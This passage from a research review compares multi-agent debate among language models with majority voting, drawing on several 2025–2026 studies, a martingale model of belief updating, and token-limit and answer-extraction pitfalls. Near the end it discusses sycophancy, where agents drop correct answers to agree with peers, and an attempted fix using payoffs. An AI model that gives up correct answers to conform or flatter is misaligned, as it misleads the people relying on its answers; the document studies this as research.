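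A second group, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), got similar results in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*. They ran five agents for five rounds, including the opening answers, on newer samples from the same two model families and sizes. Debate was less accurate than the vote in 11 of 16 comparisons, by up to 8 points. It did better with both models on formal logic and GPQA, where accuracy was lowest, but by at most 2.6 points.

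### How answer extraction can reverse the result

Du and colleagues found that debate beat a majority vote on GSM8K, while Choi and colleagues found that it did much worse. The software that extracts the agents' answers may explain part of the difference. Choi and colleagues told every agent to end with its answer in a fixed format inside curly brackets. They then repeated the GSM8K test with Du and colleagues' extraction method.

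| Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K | Fixed format | Earlier extraction method |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 87.13 | 66.20 |
| Debate, 2 rounds | 88.67 | 75.33 |
| Majority vote | 94.00 | 67.00 |

With the earlier method, the vote drops by 27 points and debate by 13, so debate appears to win by 8 points instead of losing by 5. Choi and colleagues attribute the drop to correct answers that the program failed to find. The choice of extraction method can therefore decide which of the two appears to win. Du and colleagues used a different model, so this doesn't prove that debate's original lead in their study was an artefact.

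### Why discussion might change nothing

Choi and colleagues also offer a theory of why the discussion adds so little. It treats an agent as a set of tallies, one for each possible answer. Write $\alpha^{(k)}$ for the tally on answer $k$, and let answer 1 be the right one. An agent's belief in the right answer is that answer's share of the total:

$$p = \frac{\alpha^{(1)}}{S}, \qquad S = \alpha^{(1)} + \alpha^{(2)} + \dots + \alpha^{(K)}$$

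The tallies define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one. To answer a question, the agent draws one such set from the distribution, then draws an answer using those probabilities. Tallies of 3 and 2 give a belief of 0.6, as do tallies of 300 and 200, but the probabilities drawn with the larger tallies stay much closer to 0.6. Averaged over both steps, the agent gives the right answer with probability $p$.

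Next, the agent reads $N$ answers, including its own, and adds one to the matching tally for each. If $c$ of the $N$ answers are right, its new belief is

$$p' = \frac{\alpha^{(1)} + c}{S + N}$$

This is the standard Bayesian update for a Dirichlet distribution when new observations arrive as counts.

The last step is to find the expected value of $p'$ before anyone has answered. Suppose all the agents have the same belief $p$. Each answer is then right with probability $p$, so the expected number of right answers is $Np$. Since $\alpha^{(1)} = Sp$,

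$$\mathbb{E}[p'] = \frac{Sp + Np}{S + N} = p$$

The expected belief after the round equals the belief before it. If all the agents start with the same tallies and read the same answers, their tallies still match afterwards, so the argument applies in every later round. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which goes up and down although its expected value stays the same.

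An agent with tallies of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one has a belief of 0.6 in the right answer. If it then reads five answers from agents with the same tallies, each right answer adds 0.1 to its new belief.

| Right answers among the five | Chance | New belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 3/10 = 0.3 |
| 1 | 7.7% | 4/10 = 0.4 |
| 2 | 23.0% | 5/10 = 0.5 |
| 3 | 34.6% | 6/10 = 0.6 |
| 4 | 25.9% | 7/10 = 0.7 |
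| 5 | 7.8% | 8/10 = 0.8 |

The average of the possible new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is still 0.6. The agent's belief rises in about 34% of debates and falls in about 32%, but the falls are larger on average, so the rises and falls cancel exactly.

The theorem is about a single agent's belief, and discussion can still change the accuracy of the vote. A vote over the five opening answers is right 68.3% of the time, as in the earlier voting example. After one round, all five agents hold the same new belief because they read the same five answers. Averaging the vote's accuracy over the possible new beliefs, weighted by their chances in the table, gives 66.7%. So in this example, a round of discussion makes the vote slightly less accurate even though no agent's expected belief has changed. The agents' errors are no longer independent, because an unlucky set of opening answers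 misleads all five.

Choi and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how often a vote succeeds, but it is of little use for groups of realistic size. With two options and a belief of 0.6, it applies only to groups of more than 50.

### Does accuracy stay constant in practice?

If the theory is right, the average accuracy of individual agents, before any vote, should stay flat from round to round. Choi and colleagues plot this for both models and describe the lines as essentially flat. For Qwen2.5-7B, that description fits four benchmarks well. On HellaSwag, for example, accuracy was 79.0% after round 1 and 78.7% after round 5.

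However, the plots start at round 1, when the agents have already read each other's answers once. A single Qwen2.5-7B agent scores 81.4% on arithmetic, while five agents average 54.0% after one round of debate and 49.4% after five. On GSM8K, the corresponding scores are 87.1%, 77.4% and 72.9%. Most of the drop on both tests therefore happens before the plots begin. Accuracy on formal logic falls more gradually, from 49.4% after round 1 to 40.5% after round 5. Debate reduced accuracy on all three tests, and the martingale model doesn't explain why.

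Part of the loss in maths may come from the experiment's limit of 512 tokens per response. An agent that works through four other solutions could run out of space before it states its own answer. After two rounds, individual agents were right on only 48.8% of the arithmetic problems, yet the vote was right on 76%, which can happen only if many of the wrong answers were scattered or missing. That is consistent with agents running out of space, but Choi and colleagues don't report how many responses hit the limit.

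They also tested the theory more directly on formal logic, using the sparse layout. They stopped a debate after a given round, ran the next round five times, and compared the average accuracy of those runs with the accuracy before them. In six comparisons, three per model, accuracy changed by between −0.5 and +2.3 points. This supports the theory better than the plots do, although it covers only one benchmark of 126 questions.

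### When agents start with different beliefs

The proof relies on each agent's belief being equal to the average belief of the agents it reads. Without that condition, the same calculation gives

$$\mathbb{E}[p_i'] = \frac{S p_i + N\bar{p}}{S + N}$$

where $p_i$ is the agent's own belief and $\bar{p}$ is the average belief in the group it reads. Agents now move towards the average. Suppose five fully connected agents have an average belief of 0.6 and tallies that each total 5. An agent at 0.8 can expect to fall to 0.7, and one at 0.4 can expect to rise to 0.5. The weaker agents gain what the stronger agents lose, so the group's average still stays at 0.6.

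That balance depends on the agents being equally easy to persuade. An agent with larger tallies changes its belief less when it reads the same answers. Suppose the better of two agents has a belief of 0.8 and the worse has 0.4. If the better agent's tallies total 20 and the worse agent's total 5, one round of debate raises their expected average belief from 0.60 to 0.62. If the totals are swapped, the average falls to 0.58. Debate between unequal agents can therefore help if the better agents are also harder to persuade.

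The layout can also break the condition, even when all the agents start out equal. In a ring, agents read different sets of answers and soon hold different beliefs, so an individual agent's belief can drift towards its neighbours'. Choi and colleagues give an example with four agents. The average belief across a ring still stays constant if all the agents' tallies have the same total, because the same number of agents read each answer. This may be why the sparse debates behaved much like the fully connected ones.

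### When agents weigh the arguments

A more doubtful assumption is that an agent counts answers and ignores the reasoning behind them. If that were literally true, sending the reasoning would be pointless.

Suppose the worked example is changed so that correct solutions are more convincing, and each right answer adds 2 to its tally while each wrong answer adds 1. The expected belief then rises from 0.60 to 0.68 in one round. If wrong answers are more convincing and add 2 while right answers add 1, it falls to 0.51.

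Several papers build this idea into the theory. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a term for an agent's own critique of what it has read, and proves that belief in the correct answer tends to rise when the critique favours the truth. Zhu and colleagues weight each answer by the confidence the agent states in it, and prove that expected belief in the correct answer rises as long as more confident answers are more often right. Untrained models tend to be confident even when they're wrong, so they trained theirs to state confidence more accurately and to use it when revising answers.

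*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) concludes that debate can beat a majority vote, which seems to contradict Choi and colleagues. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares the two theories, which start from different assumptions. In Hu and colleagues' model, agents use each other's responses to infer a hidden concept behind the question, so a response can carry more information than a single vote. Both theorems can be correct, and which one describes a given debate depends on how the models respond to each other.

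Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, tested whether agents use the reasoning in explanations or only count answers. They used two small models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo3-7B, on GPQA and a corrected version of MMLU. They took correct and incorrect explanations of equal length from saved debates and deleted every mention of the answer, so that agents had no answers to count. Agents leaned more towards the right answer after correct explanations than after incorrect ones, with both models on both benchmarks. In the weakest case, the average difference was equivalent to multiplying the odds of the right answer by about seven.

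The number of messages supporting an answer also mattered. In another of their tests, agents read three short messages that supported the right answer without giving the reasoning, and average accuracy rose from 32.5% to 65.5%. Most of the increase came from OLMo3-7B, which gained 56 points on one benchmark and 58 on the other, while Qwen3-4B gained 14 and 4. OLMo3-7B therefore behaves much more like the agents in the counting model. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) likewise finds that weaker agents can defer to a consensus instead of engaging with the evidence.

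Counting answers also fails to explain how some language models update their beliefs. Choi and colleagues model an agent's new belief as a weighted average of its old belief and the share of answers it has just read, so the new belief always lies between the two. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that in some model families, agents' beliefs move outside the range of opinions in the group, which no averaging rule can reproduce.

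The martingale describes some models and not others, so it is best treated as a baseline, as Zhao and colleagues do. In their debates, Qwen2.5-3B showed no upward drift over five rounds, as the theory predicts, while the newer Qwen3-4B remained more accurate than a majority vote on its opening answers. That comparison doesn't hold the number of answers equal, but it suggests that better models may benefit more from reading each other's answers.

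### Protecting correct answers

If discussion is neutral because corrective and harmful flips cancel out, preventing some harmful flips should make it useful. Choi and colleagues first tested an ideal version of this with Qwen2.5-7B. Whenever an agent gave the right answer, the program locked that answer in for the rest of the debate. Average accuracy after five fully connected rounds rose from 70.84% to 82.89%, above the 76.91% from majority vote.

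No one can use this method in practice, because the program needs the answer key to know which answers to lock. It also overstates what better discussion could achieve, because an agent that guesses again each round until it is right will improve without learning anything from its peers. Even so, the locked debates scored at most 94% on arithmetic, against 99% for the plain vote. This may be because two right answers can win a vote against three different wrong ones, but lose if discussion leads the three wrong agents to settle on the same answer.

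Choi and colleagues then tried two versions that use the majority answer in place of the answer key. In the "conformist" version, an agent that agrees with the previous round's majority keeps its answer. In the "follower" version, each agent has a 30% chance of adopting the majority answer and otherwise responds as usual. The table shows average accuracy in the fully connected layout. The ordinary debate scores differ slightly from those above because the paper gives different formal logic scores in its two comparisons.

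| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 73.32 | 70.84 |
| Conformist | 76.25 | 75.24 |
| Follower | 76.29 | 75.77 |
| Vote, no debate | 76.91 | 76.91 |

Both changes recover most of the accuracy that ordinary debate loses, mainly on arithmetic and GSM8K. But neither beats the vote on average, even with three to six times as many answers. This makes sense because both pull agents back towards the majority, so they mainly stop the discussion from undoing the opening vote. They can't identify a correct answer that only a minority of the agents hold, which is the only case where discussion could improve on the vote.

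## Debate and voting given the same budget

In the previous section, peer debate mostly failed to beat a majority vote even though it used more answers. In the studies below, the two methods have roughly equal budgets. They tie in the broadest study. Debate leads by one to three points in two others, but much of that lead comes from a single school subject or lies within sampling error.

### Nine answers each

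Ferreira and colleagues gave 23 open-weight models 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. They compared debates among three copies of a model, each producing nine answers, with votes over nine samples from the same model, drawn at the same mix of temperatures. The table shows average accuracy over the 23 models, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Single model | Debate | Vote over nine samples |
|---|---|---|---|
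| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| Average | 80.4 | 84.4 | 84.8 |

Debate beat a single call by 3 to 7 points on GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA. Voting gained about as much as debate on GSM8K and MMLU, and scored 2.3 points higher than debate on CommonsenseQA (p = 0.011). Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total as voting. The arithmetic test can't separate the methods because most of the models score 100% or close to it.

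Part of the gain over a single call probably has little to do with reasoning. Llama-3.2-3B alone scored 17% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so many of its responses probably contained no usable answer. Debate raised its score to 49% and voting to 45%, since a group needs usable answers from only some of its members. Without this model, debate's average gain on MMLU falls from 6.6 points to 5.5.

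During the discussion, agents changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%, counting each agent on each problem as one case. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. In ten teams of three different models, a vote on the opening answers averaged 84.6%, one exchange raised this to 87.2%, and three further rounds left it between 87.0% and 87.5%. A study that compared debate only with a vote on the three opening answers would therefore have found a clear gain, whereas debate ties with a vote that also gets nine answers.

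### Two errors in the token limits

In Ferreira and colleagues' first results, debate was clearly behind because it ran out of space in the model's context window, the largest amount of text the model can handle at once, including both prompt and response. A debate's prompts grow with every round, and a model in thinking mode can write tens of thousands of tokens per turn. Once the prompt nearly fills the window, the model has no room left to answer, so it returns an empty response, which the scoring program marks wrong.

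This happened to five models that ran with context windows of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. When seven copies of Qwen3.5-27B debated GSM8K and MMLU questions, at least 93% of the final responses were empty. Across teams of three, five and seven agents, debate trailed voting by an average of 1.84 points. The gap fell to 0.06 points after Ferreira and colleagues reran the affected debates with a window of about 131,000 tokens.

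A second error favoured debate on GPQA-Diamond. The software set each model's token limit by checking for known model names, and it missed eight of the thinking models, which got 4,096 tokens per response instead of 40,960. Independent samples often ran out of tokens in the middle of a solution, while debaters could finish in a later round by building on their peers' answers. With the wrong limit, debate led the vote by 3.2 points and appeared to help on hard questions. With the correct limit, a single call scored 49.1%, debate 54.3% and the vote 54.9%.

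Some of the published scores still look odd. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Qwen3.5-27B got 78% by itself, 70% with the vote and 53% in debate. Qwen3.5-9B got 72% by itself and 61% with the vote. Losses this large suggest that responses were still being cut off. Leaving out the three Qwen3.5 models widens the vote's average lead on this benchmark from 2.0 points to about 2.8, so their odd scores don't explain that lead.

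### A lead over twenty samples

Zhao and colleagues report the best result for debate. Four copies of Qwen3-4B each answered and then revised three times, producing 16 answers in total. Debate averaged 74.79%, compared with 71.58% for a vote over 20 samples. With OLMo3-7B, debate averaged 60.12% and the vote 58.24%.

These averages cover eight test sets of very different sizes. The largest has 739 questions from AMC12, a US school mathematics contest. Five others have 60 questions each, and each covers one subject from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU. The table below combines four of the MMLU-Redux subjects and adds a row, calculated from the published percentages, that counts every question equally.

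| Test (questions) | Qwen vote | Qwen debate | OLMo vote | OLMo debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC12 (739) | 91.20 | 92.69 | 87.01 | 86.33 |
| MATH500, competition maths (300) | 92.33 | 91.67 | 88.33 | 85.33 |
| GPQA (346) | 49.13 | 52.31 | 35.55 | 39.31 |
| MMLU-Redux, moral questions (60) | 30.00 | 50.00 | 25.00 | 23.33 |
| MMLU-Redux, four other subjects (240) | 77.50 | 77.92 | 57.50 | 61.67 |
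| Average of the eight test sets | 71.58 | 74.79 | 58.24 | 60.12 |
| All 1,685 questions counted equally | 78.64 | 80.59 | 70.27 | 70.74 |

With Qwen3-4B, debate leads voting by 3.21 points, of which 2.5 come from the 60 moral questions. When every question counts equally, the lead is 33 questions, or 2.0 points, which is about two standard errors. With OLMo3-7B, the equally weighted lead is eight questions, well within sampling error.

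The result on the moral questions is also unstable. Zhao and colleagues later ran plain debate five more times at the same temperature, and Qwen3-4B averaged 67.67% on these questions, up from 50.00% in the main test. The five runs differed by only a point or two, so sampling chance probably doesn't explain the increase. They did not rerun the 20-sample vote, so the comparison between debate and voting rests on a single run.

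Even so, Qwen3-4B seems to gain something from discussion that extra samples don't provide. A vote on the four agents' opening answers got 1,315 of the 1,685 questions right, and the vote over 20 samples got 1,325. Five rounds of discussion among the four agents got 1,357. Adding samples had nearly stopped improving the vote, as one would expect when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer to the questions it finds hard. An argument might correct those answers where more samples can't, since Qwen3-4B does respond to the reasoning in its peers' explanations.

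### Right answers recovered and right answers lost

Zhao and colleagues also give an exact way to account for debate's gain over a vote on the opening answers. Every question falls into one of three groups. On a share $V$ of them, the opening vote is right. On a share $H$, the vote is wrong but at least one agent has the right answer. On the remaining share $N$, no agent has it. The gain is then

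$$G = H R + N I - V L$$

where $R$ is the share of the right minority answers that debate recovers, $I$ is the share of questions in the last group that debate gets right anyway, and $L$ is the share of right majorities that it turns into wrong answers.

Here is an example with invented numbers, for a test of 1,000 questions.

| Opening answers | Questions | What debate changes |
|---|---|---|
| The majority is right | 700 | 35 become wrong ($L$ = 5%) |
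| Only a minority is right | 100 | 40 become right ($R$ = 40%) |
| Nobody is right | 200 | 10 become right ($I$ = 5%) |

Debate answers 40 + 10 − 35 = 15 more questions correctly than voting, a gain of 1.5 points. It recovers 40% of the correct minority answers and overturns only 5% of the correct majorities, but the two effects nearly cancel because correct majorities are seven times as common. If debate overturned 8% of them, it would lose 56 questions instead of 35 and score 0.6 points below voting.

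In real debates among four copies of Qwen3-4B, averaged over five benchmarks, at least one copy had the right answer but was outvoted on 7.4% of questions. Debate recovered about half of these and damaged 5% of the right majorities, with a net gain of 2.3 points. OLMo3-7B did worse on MATH500. The right answer was outvoted on 3 to 6% of questions, but all four types of team that Zhao and colleagues tried scored lower after debating than in their opening vote.

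The formula holds by definition for any method that starts from a set of opening answers, so it can explain a result but not predict one. Zhao and colleagues do predict that teams whose right answers are outvoted more often should gain more from debate. Across 20 combinations of team and benchmark, the correlation between outvoted right answers and gains from debate was 0.77. Some of this correlation is automatic, because both quantities are calculated by subtracting the opening vote's score, so a low score raises both.

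The baseline in the formula is a vote on the four opening answers, not on 16 or 20. Debate can therefore have a positive $G$ and still lose to a vote with the same budget, as the mixed teams did in Ferreira and colleagues' rounds test.

With four agents, about 9% of the opening votes were ties. Zhao and colleagues use a judge to settle ties, so the judge could in principle have produced the gain. But applying the judge straight to the opening answers added only 0.36 points on average, compared with 2.42 after three rounds of discussion. They also tested whether debaters do better when the prompt tells them to verify their answers. Accuracy was 78.17% with this instruction and 78.10% with the ordinary debate prompt. This makes it less likely that peer debate fell behind reflection in Li and colleagues' study merely because its prompts didn't tell agents to check for errors.

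### Accuracy for the cost

In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) compared four methods in 34 configurations. They mainly used Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model without a thinking mode, on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. They repeated the comparison on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and with the model's 8-billion-parameter version.

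Mixture-of-agents, the only one of the four methods not introduced earlier, starts with a layer of agents that answer independently. In each later layer, every agent reads all the answers from the previous layer and combines them into a better one. A single aggregator then writes the final answer. The method resembles peer debate, but agents see only the previous layer's answers, so the prompts don't grow, and the aggregator combines the answers instead of taking a vote.

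The table shows the most accurate configuration of each method on MMLU-Pro, at up to about 20 times the cost of a single call.

| Method | Best configuration | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | | 64.3% |
| Reflection | | below 64.3% |
| Majority vote | 10 samples | 68.7% |
| Peer debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 agents, 4 layers | 71.4% |

Wunderlich and colleagues recommend a vote for budgets up to about three times that of a single call, because mixture-of-agents doesn't fit into so small a budget. Above that they recommend mixture-of-agents, which achieves most of its gain at about five times the budget of a single call. Reflection was never worth the budget it used in this test. Its prompt always required feedback that "suggests a clear improvement", even when the first answer was right. In debate, adding agents improved accuracy up to four agents,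 while adding rounds helped little or lowered accuracy. The most accurate debates on BBH and with the smaller model also had only two rounds.

Debate beat voting by 13 questions out of 1,000, less than one standard error. Comparing each method's best configuration also favours debate, because Wunderlich and colleagues tried 12 configurations of debate and 15 of mixture-of-agents, but only four sample sizes for voting, one of which was a single call. The highest of 12 noisy scores tends to beat the highest of four even if the methods are equally good. Their data are therefore compatible with the tie Ferreira and colleagues found. Mixture-of-agents' lead of 27 questions also falls just short of the usual threshold for significance, but it is more believable because the method was among the most efficient on both benchmarks and with both model sizes.

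The extra computation helped most on hard questions. Where a single call succeeded less than a quarter of the time, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 17.4% with 15 to 20 times the computation. On easy questions, accuracy rose from 94.4% to 96.6%. Voting usually fails on questions that a model mostly gets wrong, but the published figures average all the methods together, so they don't show whether discussion does better on those questions.

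### Personas and mixed teams

If copies of one model make the same mistakes, making the agents different should help. Ferreira and colleagues tested this in three ways. The simplest was to sample at different temperatures, which changed voting accuracy by less than half a point.

They also wrote 50 unusual personas for the agents, such as a forensic pathologist who works backwards from a failure, and measured how much the personas in a team differed. They took the model's internal representation of each persona as a list of numbers, calculated the cosine similarity of each pair, and put the results in a matrix $S$. The diversity score is its determinant, $D = \det(S)$. For two personas with similarity $s$, this is $1 - s^2$, so it is 0 for identical personas and 1 for unrelated ones.

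Teams with the highest possible diversity did worse than plain debate on all four benchmarks. They scored 88.5% versus 91.2% on GSM8K, and 73.9% versus 78.3% on CommonsenseQA. One model, Ministral-3-8B, lost 33 points on CommonsenseQA and accounts for about a third of the average loss there.

The losses were larger when Ferreira and colleagues chose the three most similar personas instead (4.3 points on GSM8K, 4.2 on MMLU and 7.3 on CommonsenseQA), so diversity itself was not the cause. They conclude that playing any role uses up capacity that a small model needs for the question, and that this hurts stronger models less. But the tested personas include a "pre-lingual infant" and a sceptic who always argues against the majority, and such roles could lower accuracy simply because the model follows its instructions. Ferreira and colleagues also wrote 50 moderate professional personas but used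 them only for early calibration, so their results provide little evidence about how a role such as "careful mathematician" affects accuracy. Choi and colleagues' milder personas had mixed effects.

Mixing different models is the most promising form of diversity because models from different companies have learned different things. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three models and compared each team's debate with a vote over nine samples from the same models. Debate averaged 88.4% and the vote 89.4%, a difference of 1.04 points before rounding (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 1.61). On a second set of questions, the vote led by 0.93 points. Giving the more accurate models more weight in the vote widened its lead to 1.35 points.

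Mixing models helps, and a vote is enough to get the benefit. In 19 cases, a debating team of weak or middling models beat its own best member by at least 10 points. In those cases the average gain was 13.5 points with debate and 16.4 with voting. Of the ten types of team, only those made up entirely of strong models did better with debate, by 0.44 points. The difference is small, but it fits the suggestion from Zhao and colleagues' work that better models get more out of discussion.

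Weaker members also lower a mixed team's accuracy. When Wunderlich and colleagues replaced 70-billion-parameter agents in a mixture-of-agents with 8-billion-parameter ones, accuracy fell with every replacement, from 71.4% with none replaced to 52.9% with all five. Three large agents in two layers scored 70.1%, while three large and two small agents in four layers used more compute and scored 67.5%.

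Zhao and colleagues instead look for diversity within a single model. They make small random changes to its weights (the numbers learned in training) to create hundreds of slightly different versions, each a little better or worse on particular questions. They then pick four that between them answer as many practice questions correctly as possible. In five runs, these teams beat plain debate by 1.5 points with Qwen3-4B and 2.0 with OLMo3-7B. A variant that needs no answer key gained about 1 point with each model. Zhao and colleagues don't compare the selected teams with an equally large vote over the same four versions, so voting without discussion might produce some or all of this gain.

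### What counts as the same budget

The studies differ in what they hold equal between debate and voting. Ferreira and colleagues match the number of answers, and Wunderlich and colleagues match estimated computing time. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) matches the tokens that the agents generate. Its theoretical result is that voting does at least as well as debate under this constraint, because reading other agents' work uses up capacity that each agent could have spent on its own answer. In its experiments, access to peers' text did not reliably raise the best accuracy an individual agent could reach.

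Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, allowed at most 960 generated tokens per question. This budget covered either one answer, a vote over three samples of up to 320 tokens each, or a debate of seven short calls in which two agents criticise each other and a moderator decides. The questions came from GSM8K and from MuSiQue, which requires the model to combine facts from several passages.

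| Model and dataset | One answer | Vote over three | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MuSiQue | 39.7 | 40.3 | 43.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B, MuSiQue | 48.3 | 49.0 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 81.3 | 83.3 | 60.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B, GSM8K | 90.7 | 74.7 | 79.3 |

No method is consistently best, and the token ceiling probably explains some of the differences. A debater had only 192 tokens for its opening answer, which is little space for a maths word problem. On GSM8K, Ministral scored 16 points lower with voting than with a single answer, and some samples contained no answer. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the sampling temperature, but the limit of 320 tokens per sample is another possible cause. On MuSiQue, where answers are short, voting and debate had the same ceiling, but the median vote used between 26 and 117 tokens and the median debate between 422 and 518.

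How large a budget debate needs depends heavily on the unit used to measure it. Wunderlich and colleagues' formula accounts for the fact that a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one by one. With their hardware figures, reading a token takes about a twelfth as long as writing one. The next table applies this to Ferreira and colleagues' token counts to estimate how many independent samples would use the same budget as one of their nine-answer debates.

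| Unit of budget | Samples that cost as much as the debate |
|---|---|
| Answers | 9 |
| Generated tokens | 9 to 10 |
| Estimated computing time | about 12 |
| Measured running time | about 14 |
| All tokens, read and written | about 31 |

Even so, the unit used to measure the budget would rarely change which method is more accurate, because voting soon stops improving as samples are added. In Wunderlich and colleagues' test it levelled off at around ten samples, and in Zhao and colleagues' test going from four samples to 20 added 0.6 points. Matching all tokens instead of answers would therefore mostly make debate look less efficient. Thinking models on hard questions may be an exception. On GPQA-Diamond with the corrected limits, debate tied with the nine-sample vote while generating only about 0.6 times as many tokens, because agents that had seen their peers' answers finished sooner.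 Matching generated tokens would leave the vote with five or six samples, which could put debate ahead.

### Debating only when the model is unsure

Most questions don't need a debate, so a workflow can save tokens by starting one only when the first answer looks doubtful. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* decides this from the probabilities the model assigned to its answer's tokens. The workflow stops if they are high; otherwise, a second agent challenges the answer, and further agents may add support or expertise until the first agent is confident.

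With Gemini 2.0 Flash on MATH-500, this method scored 87.2% and used about 1,100 tokens per question. A vote over seven samples scored 86.4% with 5,200 tokens, and a debate among three agents scored 74.8% with 11,800. The token savings are large enough to be convincing, but the accuracy figures may be unreliable. In the same results, GPT-4.1-mini scored 73.0% on MATH-500, which mixes difficulty levels, and 79.8% on a set of only the hardest problems. The higher score on the harder set is difficult to explain unless the grading marked some correct answers wrong.

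Hu and colleagues tried a simpler trigger, starting a debate only when three samples gave three different answers. This beat the best single method on MuSiQue by 1.3 points with Llama and 1.7 with Ministral, but neither gain was statistically significant. With Llama, the vote was right on only 16% of these questions, so debate had few correct answers to overturn. It corrected 16 wrong votes and overturned two right ones. But the trigger misses most of the questions on which debate would help. Of the 47 votes that debate corrected with Llama, 31 were on questions where at least two of the three samples had agreed on a wrong answer.

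## How peers change a correct answer to a wrong one

Debate lowers the agents' average accuracy when more answers change from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested teams of agents with equal and unequal abilities. The vote after debate was less accurate than the opening vote in 21 of 30 comparisons.

### Ten teams before and after debate

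The three-agent teams used GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the much weaker Mistral-7B. Each team debated for two rounds after giving its opening answers. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a vote before and after debate, averaged over five runs of 100 questions.

| Team | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT alone | 74.8 | 82.6 | 93.2 |
| Llama alone | 57.0 | 55.6 | 76.4 |
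| Mistral alone | 41.6 | 34.0 | 34.2 |
| 3 GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| 1 of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
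| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| 3 Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |

On CommonsenseQA, all ten teams lost accuracy, by an average of 3.4 points. Several of these losses are smaller than their standard errors, but a loss in every team is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the teams share models. The average loss on MMLU was also 3.4 points, but three teams improved. On GSM8K, six teams improved and the average change was close to zero.

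Choi and colleagues found the largest losses in maths, the reverse of the pattern in Wynn and colleagues' study. Losses in maths may have been smaller in that study because it allowed responses four times as long.

Wynn and colleagues stress that debate can hurt even when strong models outnumber weak ones. The evidence is thin for GPT-4o-mini. Teams with two GPT agents lost accuracy in five of six comparisons, but never by more than 2.2 points, which is within the noise. The evidence is much stronger for the team of two Llamas and one Mistral. It lost 7 to 8 points on each of the three benchmarks, about twice as much as three Llamas did, and ended up below a single Llama on all of them.

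Debate caused a similar loss of accuracy among small models that grade solutions. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave agents the reference answer and asked them to decide whether a student's solution was correct. No debating team matched its strongest member working alone. The best team of different models scored 84.52%, 3.29 points below its strongest member.

The opening vote in Wynn and colleagues' mixed teams is an odd baseline, though. Mistral alone solves 34.2% of GSM8K problems, so in a team of two Mistral agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent, at least one Mistral agent can be right on at most 68.4% of them. If the program broke ties at random, the team's vote could score at most about 79%, but it scored 90.2%. The program must often have counted GPT's answer alone, either because ties went to GPT or because Mistral's answers were unusable. Debate in that team was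 therefore being compared with something close to GPT-4o-mini by itself.

### Correct agents in the minority

Wynn and colleagues also tracked individual agents' answers from round to round. Most agents that were wrong stayed wrong, and agents switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Correct agents were more likely to switch when fewer of the other two agreed with them. On GSM8K, Llama gave up correct answers far more often than GPT or Mistral, so more capable models aren't always less susceptible.

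One possible cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to. Wynn and colleagues tried to counter it by telling agents that they would earn a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and should maximise the total. Flips from correct to wrong answers did not become noticeably rarer, and in many cases they became more common. This result doesn't rule out conformity, because an agent that treats agreement as evidence will follow the majority even if its only goal is to be correct, and the payoff doesn't help it identify the correct answer.

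A correct agent may also switch to a wrong answer for reasons unrelated to its peers. An agent is more likely to be the only correct one on a hard question, where its answer is least stable, so it might have changed its answer on a second attempt anyway. Testing this requires a control group of agents that answer again without seeing other agents' answers.

### Persuasion or simply answering again

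*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with independent revision. Three copies of a model gave opening answers and then debated for three rounds. In the control condition, the same agents revised their answers for three rounds without seeing their peers' responses. The 2,400 questions covered knowledge and reasoning, moral judgement, and safety, including whether to refuse a harmful request.

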